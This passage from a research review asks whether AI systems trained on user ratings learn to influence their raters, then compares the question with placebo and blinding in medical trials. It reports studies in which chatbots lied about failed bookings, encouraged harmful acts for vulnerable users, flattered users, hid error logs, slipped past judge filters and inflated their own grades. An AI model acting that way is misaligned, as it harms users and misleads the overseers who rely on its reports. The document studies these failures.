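| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the user's outlook improve, and can still cause harmful influence |
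| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how the user's evaluations develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring everything later | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to know which is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every one the user could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

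They conclude that each objective either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. If a therapy chatbot's user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot optimizing initial reward will encourage those patterns. Initial reward can even push people away from their starting values, though it seems to leave the system no reason to change anyone's mind. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, so the system urges him to become one, and he then hates the life.

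These are small invented examples with invented rewards. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. ParetoUD, for instance, does well in the landlord example because the user, if asked in advance, would presumably rate being lied to below being left alone, and would be glad to see the lease clause. It does badly when someone objects now to a change they would later welcome.

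Carroll and colleagues give an example of this too. Diana is tired and on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her and she exercises, she is energised and wants it to keep nudging her. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob. No rule based only on the structure of the model can give both answers. The landlord example raised the same difficulty, since the lie and the correction follow the same arrows in the causal graph.

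For beliefs, at least, a designer can add the missing information, which is whether the belief is true. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could evaluate events as the user would if their beliefs were correct. The lie would then get no credit for the settlement that never happened. The correction would still get credit, as long as the evaluation included the user's sleep as well as their legal position. A user with correct beliefs would never have feared eviction, but could still recognise that lying awake for weeks is bad.

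### When a system inflates what its evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines one way an AI system can benefit from people's false beliefs. It studies systems that learn from people who see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software, and a person rates the agent's work by reading the log. The agent can hide error messages. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, training will teach the agent to hide failures.

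Let *G* be the true value of what happened and *G*_obs the value that the person expects, given what they can see. The *overestimation error* is:

*E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*)

A system's behaviour shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference behaviour, if the person is more wrong in the system's favour (a higher average overestimation error) and the system looks better as a result (a higher average *G*_obs).

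Lang and colleagues also define an underestimation error, which occurs when things are better than they look. They use the term *overjustification* for when a system sacrifices too much to reduce this error, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove a theorem for cases where what happened fully determines what the person sees. Suppose the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. Then the first must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

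One remedy is to build a model of the person's beliefs into the learning process. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four settings. The system found the best action in three of them but still hid the errors in the fourth. Even this partial success required knowing how the evaluator forms beliefs, which is hard to know for a real user.

Their analysis leaves out systems that influence what people observe by telling them how things turned out, as the assistant does when it lies about the landlord. But the definition is easy to extend to them. Suppose relief based on a falsehood is worth nothing. The real settlement has *G* = *G*_obs = 1.0, so its overestimation error is 0. The lie has *G* = 0 and *G*_obs = 1.2, so its error is 1.2. It also looks better than the settlement, so it counts as deceptive inflation. The groundless fear is an underestimation, which the correction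 removes. On this assumption, the definition separates two actions that the causal graph could not.

A hedonist would instead count the user's relief as a real benefit while the lie lasts, so *G* would also be 1.2 and the overestimation error would be 0. By this definition of wellbeing, the lie wouldn't count as deceptive inflation. A developer therefore can't measure deceptive inflation without first deciding what counts as wellbeing. They could avoid the question by forbidding the assistant to lie, regardless of how a lie would affect the user. That would rule out the false settlement, but it might not protect Alice, because an assistant can soothe someone's worries about their health without saying anything false.

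## Do AI systems trained on user feedback learn to influence the people who give it?

In the landlord example, coaching the user earns the assistant the most reward, but an assistant wouldn't necessarily learn to do it. Training can reinforce only behavior the model produces, and a model that has already had safety training may hardly ever coach users this way.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce such behaviour anyway. They trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings.

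| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
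| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Asks a question that gives away their opinion | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Language models played the users. One model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and others rated the chatbot's replies. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked with the users, and the researchers picked the conversations with especially high or low ratings. They then trained it to make replies like those in the high-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the low-rated ones less likely. They used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation. They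 repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The chatbot found this behaviour through random variation in its own replies, without being shown how. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

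The lie about the booking closely resembles the false settlement with the landlord, because the user believes something false and gives a sincere rating. In therapy talk, by contrast, the user asks for encouragement, gets it and rates it highly, with no change in how they rate. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*. They avoid the term *feedback tampering* because they think it fits deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as to their values. In the notation of the landlord example, the chatbot mostly found replies that did well under the existing reporting process *P*. The experiment didn't test whether it would learn to change *P*, as coaching does.

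### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Realistically, not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems would reward it for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in therapy talk. Exploitable users had a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful support. The others seemed independent and did not reward it.

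When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the users' backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

Behaviour like this would barely change the average report. If an assistant coached one user in 50 to add 1.5 points to their life-satisfaction score, the average would rise by 0.03 points. Standard tests might miss it too. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored the same as before training on benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery).

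The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. The researchers point out that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. Even so, a developer hoping to train a system that cares about wellbeing could easily find it reassuring.

### Do safety data and judges help?

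Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. These examples did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the data. But they improved its benchmark scores, so it looked safer than it was.

A second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The judge often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

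In booking assistance, the judge made the problem harder to see. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had worked and learned instead to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In conversations about therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones the judge missed.

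A filter on the landlord assistant could fail in the same way. It might catch the assistant claiming that most people answer 8, but miss it bringing up the user's closest friends just before the satisfaction question. That mention might be enough to raise the user's answer, given how much question order moved the answers in Gallup's poll.

### How much do simulated users tell us?

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so their experiments show what training does when some users are exploitable, but not how many real people are. Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic, but argue from the 2% result that a few such people are enough to produce this effect.

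This is a fair reply, though real ratings are much scarcer than simulated ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a Love reaction. If just 2% of the people who gave those reactions were exploitable, a model would have far less to learn from. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further, so this work doesn't show what a month of conversation would do.

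Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier targets than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually has some information about the user and none about the evaluator.

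### When a model grades its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the human rater. A model rewarded for the quality of its summaries can increase its reward by writing better summaries, which they call task optimisation, or by taking control of the measurement, which they call signal manipulation. Signal manipulation is also known as *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

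They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- **Control:** the reward was an external score for the answer.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from how the grade affected the model's reward. Africa and Ting prove that if honest work earns at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1, and full marks always earn 1, then the model gains at least 1 − *r* on average each time it awards itself full marks.

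The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting average accuracy from the average self-grade. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. In the Selfgrade condition, it was only about 0.20 on film reviews, for which a right answer is easier to recognise. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got 75% of the problems right.

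The 0.55 probably overstates how overconfident the models were. The external score for summaries, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary usually scores well below 1. A model that rated a decent summary 0.7 would therefore look overconfident. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative and suggests that giving the model control of its reward added about 0.37.

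Like a grade for a summary, a life-satisfaction rating is ambiguous and has no right answer to check it against, which makes it easier to inflate. But inflating it is harder for an assistant than inflating grades was for these models, because the models wrote the grades themselves and an assistant has to get a person to write the rating.

### Chatbots with real users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it.

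OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the update, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

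Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that user ratings can enter the training of a widely used model and that users' approval can help a worse version get released. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison between versions with and without the ratings. OpenAI also reported no measure of users' wellbeing. Nothing suggests that the model had changed how people rate, and it may have given them more of what they already liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

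Meta's experiment with Love reactions isolates the cause better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta randomly assigned real users to three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted Love reactions. Compared with the version trained with no weight on these reactions, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight and by 28% with a higher one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

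The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When training pushed too hard for Love reactions, the model also began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so a loving goodbye can get one even if the answer is no better. This is probably the closest behaviour to coaching that developers have reported from real products.

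A higher training reward doesn't always mean that people are more pleased. Developers usually train on a second model's prediction of what users will like, and a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in that prediction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, the twelfth of which exploited such errors without misleading users. The second model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, well above the usual range, but a measure of how heavily people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

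### Are people better off with the AI they rate highly?

None of these developers reported whether their users' lives improved. Several recent randomised trials have measured wellbeing or a related outcome, but the researchers chose how the AI behaved and did not train it on participants' ratings.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of feeling and signs of personal interest, while others were cool and formal. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the formal ones.

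| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, 0 to 100 | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was, 0 to 100 | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, 0 to 100 | +0.2, not significant |
| Mood just after a conversation, in percentage points | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, in percentage points | +6.0 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

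The emotional health score combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score combined loneliness and social connection. The range around the first result is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny difference between the two kinds of chatbot. We can't tell from this trial how either kind compares with having no chatbot, because every participant had one.

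The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute. The trial assigned 2,302 people to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies if they were in the control group. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who got personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

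Immediately afterwards, personal advice left people with slightly lower wellbeing than hobby talk did (an estimated difference of −0.09 on the combined wellbeing score). By the follow-up, the difference had nearly disappeared (−0.02, with a range that included zero).

When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers. Neither the ratings nor wellbeing favoured personal advice, so this isn't quite another case of high ratings without better lives. Within both groups, people who said they had followed the advice rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale and reported larger gains in wellbeing. The researchers warn that the advice may not have caused those gains. People who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely to follow advice, and some may have given the answers they thought the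 researchers expected.

The gap is wider in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. People who used a sycophantic AI found their conversations with it more helpful, and felt better afterwards, than people who used a neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. In a separate study of 500 people who tried three styles of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

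Social satisfaction is only part of wellbeing, and the drop is small. People with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as before. The drop was tied to how close the AI came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises people's expectations of human relationships. If so, these people might have enjoyed their friends less, or enjoyed them just as much but rated them against a higher standard. An AI system can lower a wellbeing report, as well as raise it, by changing how people rate their experience.

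Two other studies measured how people responded to an AI but not their later wellbeing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. How useful they found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, so a developer who credited a new feature for a change in ratings over a week could easily be wrong.

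### Three separate claims

One possible reading of all this is that AI systems learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings while their lives get no better. This reading combines the claims that ratings rise, that wellbeing does not, and that the system raised the ratings by changing what people believed or how they answered, without improving what the ratings were supposed to measure.

Someone can sincerely like a chatbot and be no better off for using it, just as they can enjoy a television series that doesn't improve their life. Likeability and wellbeing are different things, so a gap between them doesn't mean that either measurement is wrong.

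| Study | Ratings rose | Wellbeing did not | The system acted through the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, from simulated users | Not measured, though much of the advice was plainly harmful | Yes for the booking lies, in simulation; therapy talk mostly exploited existing preferences |
| Africa and Ting | Yes, the model's own grades | Not applicable, but accuracy on summaries was very low | No human rater; the model set its own grade |
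| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Early users seemed to like the update | Not measured | Not shown |
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Yes, by up to 28% | Not measured | Suggested by the loving goodbyes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes for engaging and likeable, no for helpful | Yes, compared with a formal chatbot | Not tested |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No, compared with hobby talk | Yes, compared with hobby talk | Not tested |
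| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Social satisfaction fell; overall wellbeing is a separate question | Possible, if people's standards changed |

No study here supports all three claims with real people. Kirk and colleagues give the best evidence for the first two together, but they made their chatbot warm on purpose, so their trial can't show that training on ratings would do the same. They did find a hint that it might. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, towards the moderate level that their participants found most appealing. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be one reason.

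Even the second claim is based on questionnaires, so it is strictly about reported wellbeing, though the chatbots in these trials were not rewarded for raising the questionnaire scores.

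## What do blinding and sham treatments separate in medical trials?

Medical researchers have worked for decades on distinguishing improvements in patients' lives from improvements in what patients report. Only the patient can feel a headache, so researchers testing a headache drug have to ask patients how much it hurts. They call the answer a *patient-reported outcome*. Patients who know they have had an impressive new treatment may answer differently from those who know they have had nothing.

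The usual remedy is a *placebo*, an imitation of the treatment without its active part, such as an inert pill. When the treatment is a procedure, researchers usually call the imitation a *sham*. Sham acupuncture may use a needle that doesn't pierce the skin. Some trials also have a *no-treatment arm*, a group of patients who get neither the treatment nor the imitation. *Blinding* means keeping patients, or the people who treat or assess them, from knowing who got what.

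### What each comparison subtracts

Patients' ratings can improve during a trial for at least four reasons:

- *n*: what would have happened anyway, because illnesses run their course and staff pay attention to everyone
- *e*: a real improvement that comes from expecting to get better
- *b*: a change in how patients answer, because they expect to improve or want to please the researcher
- *t*: the effect of the treatment's active part

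If these effects simply add up, ratings improve by *n* in untreated patients, by *n* + *e* + *b* in patients on placebo, and by *n* + *e* + *b* + *t* in blinded patients on the real treatment. Each comparison subtracts one group's improvement from another's.

| Comparison | What is left |
|---|---|
| Treatment against no treatment | *t* + *e* + *b* |
| Placebo against no treatment | *e* + *b* |
| Treatment against placebo, with blinding | *t* |

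The real benefit *e* and the bias *b* always appear together, so recruiting more patients makes the estimate of their sum more precise but can't separate them. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* breaks down patients' responses in much the same way, but uses a single term for the placebo effect where this list has *e* and *b*.

In a causal graph, a treatment can reach the report along three paths:

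- treatment → body → wellbeing → report
- treatment → expectation → wellbeing → report
- treatment → expectation → reporting process → report

Blinding is meant to remove the arrow from treatment to expectation. If patients can't tell which arm they are in, their expectations are the same on average in both arms, so neither of the last two paths contributes to the difference between the arms. Blinding removes both paths because they start with the same arrow, even though one goes through wellbeing and the other bypasses it.

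In the landlord example, falsely telling a user that the dispute is settled is a sham treatment. Suppose a trial assigned some users to a real settlement and told others, untruthfully, that the landlord had agreed to the same terms. Both groups would believe the same thing, so the 0.4 points that a real settlement adds through beliefs would cancel out when the groups are compared. The trial would therefore give no credit for justified relief, which is the same fault as in a reward that ignores beliefs.

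Many trials have no untreated arm, so researchers can't estimate even *e* + *b* from them, because they can't distinguish a placebo's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. *Placebo versus no treatment for people with schizophrenia* found only three trials that made this comparison, all from the 1950s, probably because doctors now think it wrong to withhold treatment.

### An asthma trial with all four arms

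Asthma is well suited to studying this because a machine can measure how much air a person can force out in one second. Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, tested four conditions on each patient, on separate visits and in random order: an inhaler containing albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. Of the 46 patients who started, 39 went through the series three times, completing all 12 visits.

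At every visit, the researchers measured patients' lung function over two hours and asked them to rate their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). They converted these ratings to percentages. They also asked patients whether they thought the treatment was genuine.

| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
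| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Thought the treatment was genuine | 73% | 66% | 85% | not applicable |

On the lung measurements, albuterol beat the placebo inhaler by 12.6 percentage points, and the placebo inhaler beat no treatment by only 0.4. But on the ratings, albuterol beat the placebo inhaler by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the placebo inhaler beat no treatment by 24. An AI system that chose treatments to maximise these ratings would have had hardly any reason to prefer the drug to the placebo inhaler.

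The 24 points are *e* + *b*. Wechsler and colleagues think reporting bias is an unlikely explanation, because untreated patients also reported improvement, although they presumably didn't expect any and had no reason to think the researchers hoped for it. This argument isn't very strong. The scale had no room for getting worse, so ordinary ups and downs would push the untreated average above zero. And explaining the untreated patients' 21% improvement doesn't explain the other 24 points.

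Patients may also have actually felt less breathless without breathing any better. The researchers suggest that people with asthma may be poor at perceiving changes in their airflow. Feeling less breathless is a benefit, and a hedonist would count it fully as a gain in wellbeing. But it could also be dangerous if someone whose airways are still narrow feels well enough not to use their inhaler.

### Placebos against no treatment

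The asthma trial was small, but *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2010) pooled 202 trials that randomly assigned patients to placebo or no treatment, for 60 health problems. In 158 of them, the outcome was a score on a scale. The table gives the benefit of placebo in standard deviations, and a positive number means patients on placebo did better.

| Who or what produced the score | Benefit of placebo | 95% interval |
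|---|---|---|
| The patient | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| An observer who needed the patient's cooperation | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| An observer who did not | 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.29 |
| A laboratory | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.01 |

The benefit shrinks as patients contribute less to the score. We would expect this if placebos only changed people's answers, or if they changed how people felt but not their blood chemistry, so we can't use the table to decide between *e* and *b*. In the 44 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the benefit was small and about the same whether patients or observers reported the outcome.

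The second row suggests that using an outside assessor doesn't solve the problem. A psychiatrist who fills in a depression rating scale is an observer, but relies largely on what the patient says. Placebos changed these scores as much as they changed patients' own ratings.

The effect on pain varied widely. Four German acupuncture trials found that sham acupuncture reduced pain by the equivalent of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, while three other pain trials of similar quality found a reduction of about 3 millimetres. An expert panel had set the smallest worthwhile change at 10 millimetres. The German researchers had told patients that the trial compared two kinds of acupuncture, without mentioning that one was a placebo. Across the review, trials that misled patients in this way found larger effects (0.39 standard deviations compared with 0.19), but this difference depended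 heavily on the German trials.

Patients know whether they have had a treatment or nothing, so trials can't blind them when comparing a placebo with no treatment. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche point out that polite patients may say what they think is socially acceptable, which would make the placebo look more useful than it is. But untreated patients are more likely to take painkillers on their own, which makes the placebo look less useful than it is. These biases probably cancel in part, though the reviewers don't claim to know which is larger.

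### The same number under another name

*Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much a treatment's apparent benefit is inflated when patients know what they are getting. It covers trials that randomly assigned some patients to a blinded comparison and others to an otherwise identical open one. Across 12 trials with 3,869 patients, treatments looked better by 0.56 standard deviations on patient-reported outcomes in the open comparisons than in the blinded ones. With that much bias, a treatment with a true benefit of 0.5 standard deviations would appear to have a benefit of 1.06.

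Ten of the 12 trials had only three arms: real acupuncture, sham acupuncture that patients believed was real, and no treatment. The open comparison, between real acupuncture and no treatment, measures *t* + *e* + *b*. The blinded comparison, between real and sham acupuncture, measures *t*. Subtracting the blinded result from the open one leaves *e* + *b*, which is the difference between sham acupuncture and no treatment. The four German trials appear in both reviews, so for those trials the earlier review reports this difference as a placebo effect and the later one reports it as bias.

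Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute the 0.56 mainly to a combination of response bias and placebo effects, and note that placebo effects can count as bias or as a clinical benefit, depending on one's purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether needles have an effect of their own should subtract *e*, but a patient who wants less pain has no reason to. A developer who wants to reward improvements in wellbeing is closer to the patient and would like to keep *e* and drop *b*, but neither review can separate the two.

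A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), seemed to contradict the 2014 result. Known as MetaBLIND, it compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same medical question, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. It reported the difference as a ratio of odds ratios, where a number below 1 means that treatments looked better in the unblinded trials. For blinding patients in trials with patient-reported outcomes, the ratio was 0.91, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 1.34. For blinding observers who rated subjective outcomes, it was 1.01, which is almost no difference.

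The width of MetaBLIND's interval can't fully explain why the study didn't find the bias. A standard formula converts a difference of *s* standard deviations into an odds ratio of exp(*s* × π/√3), so a bias of 0.56 standard deviations in the treatment's favour (*s* = −0.56) corresponds to a ratio of about 0.36. That is well outside the interval, whose lower end corresponds to a bias of about 0.27 standard deviations.

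The two results mostly concern different treatments. All 12 trials in the 2014 review tested alternative medicine, and the ten acupuncture trials produced nearly all of the bias (0.63). Acupuncture involves repeated visits, an attentive practitioner and a needle, and patients may expect a lot from it. In the other two trials, of echinacea for colds and of healing at a distance, the bias was 0.17 and not statistically significant. That would be a ratio of about 0.73, well within MetaBLIND's interval. Of the 18 meta-analyses behind MetaBLIND's figure for patients' reports, 17 were about conventional medicine, and six compared the treatment with another active one, so patients in both arms could expect to improve even without blinding.

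The designs also differ. The 2014 review compares patients randomly assigned to blinded or open conditions, whereas MetaBLIND compares trials that different teams ran in different ways. Unblinded trials may have recruited a wider range of patients or supervised treatment less closely, which could make the treatment look weaker and hide some of the bias. Patients in supposedly blinded trials may also have worked out which treatment they were getting. The result surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who still recommend blinding.

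These studies suggest that expectation has a large effect on reports when the treatment is personal, repeated and impressive, but often a small one when it is a routine pill. A chat assistant that talks to its user every day for a month seems more like an acupuncturist than a pill, though none of these trials tested a chat assistant.

### Does a placebo change the pain or only the rating?

Researchers need more than another trial arm to separate *e* from *b*. One approach is to block the body's own painkillers. Levine, Gordon and Fields reported in 1978 that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, increased pain in dental patients who had responded to a placebo. Politeness alone wouldn't explain that increase. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche accept that such laboratory work makes it unlikely that response bias accounts for all of the pain relief, but they also cite an analysis of pain experiments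 that concluded it accounts for at least part.

The evidence from brain imaging is also mixed. In *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) pooled scans of 603 healthy people from 20 studies to measure the signature, a pattern of brain activity that rises and falls with painful stimulation. Placebos lowered people's pain ratings by about 0.66 standard deviations but the signature by only 0.08.

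The scans are good evidence that placebos do little to stop pain signals reaching the brain, but weaker evidence about whether people are sincere when they say that it hurts less. The signature mainly tracks pain that comes from heat or pressure on the body, and how much something hurts also depends on attention, fear and what the person thinks the sensation means. A placebo could act on those and actually make pain less unpleasant without changing the signature much.

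Another approach is the *open-label placebo* trial, in which patients know that the pill is inert. In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) gave these pills to half of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome and told them that placebos can set off self-healing processes. After three weeks, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the untreated patients.

Telling patients that the pills are placebos makes them easier to defend ethically, but it doesn't help with measurement. The patients had heard that the pills would probably work, and they knew that they had been given something and the comparison group hadn't. Their expectations could have changed their bowels, their discomfort or their answers. When Fendel and colleagues pooled 60 open-label placebo trials in 2025, the benefit was about 0.4 standard deviations on self-reports and about 0.1 on objective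 measures, the same ambiguous pattern as with ordinary placebos.

### When patients can tell what they took

Blinding often fails. A drug's side effects may reveal which patients received it, and *The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain* cites a review of back-pain trials in which patients who got the real treatment were more likely to identify it correctly than patients who got the sham. When blinding fails, *e* and *b* are no longer equal in the two arms, so the estimate of *t* includes some of each.

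Psychedelic drugs are an extreme case, because most people can tell a strong dose from a placebo. In the second large trial of MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, 94% of patients on MDMA and 75% of those on placebo guessed correctly which they had received. The assessors who scored their symptoms didn't know who had taken what, but they relied on what patients told them. In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve the treatment, after its advisers had raised the failed blinding among other concerns.

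Patients who realise that they got the placebo may also be disappointed and report feeling worse, which widens the gap between the groups. This makes more recent results hard to interpret. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways announced that a single dose of psilocybin had beaten placebo by 3.6 points on a 60-point depression scale, in a trial of 258 people. The drug presumably caused part of that difference, but the trial can't show how much.

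Ketamine, which doctors use to treat depression, normally causes a floating, detached feeling that lets patients guess they received it. To keep the blinding intact, Lii and colleagues (2023) gave either ketamine or salt water to 40 depressed patients who were already under general anaesthesia for surgery. Both groups improved considerably, and ketamine did no better than salt water. This is only one small trial, and the anaesthetic may have interfered with ketamine's action. The trial also had no group that got neither, so nobody knows how much of the shared improvement came from hope, politeness or relief that the operation was over.

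Researchers can ask patients to guess their treatment, as Wechsler and colleagues did. CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, called for such checks in 2001, but they have since lost favour, as Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*. One difficulty is that patients who recover may conclude that they had the real treatment, in which case the improvement caused the guess rather than the reverse. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* reports that the estimated benefit of a manual therapy differed between patients who had stayed blinded and those who hadn't. The same doubt applies to this result, because patients were not randomly assigned to stay blinded or not.

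In a trial of tiny doses of psychedelics, Szigeti and colleagues (2021) had 191 people prepare their own unmarked capsules at home. Both the placebo and drug groups felt better after four weeks, with no significant difference between them. There were small differences in people's immediate reactions, but these mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what each person thought they had taken.

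### Can anyone run a blinded trial of an AI system?

People know when they are using a chatbot, so a trial that compares one with a waiting list measures *t* + *e* + *b*. Heinz and colleagues (2025) used this design to test Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults. Users' depression scores fell by an average of 51%, and users did better than people on the waiting list. By contrast, the text-message trial by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues also gave some people tips at random, and it found no significant difference between its groups.

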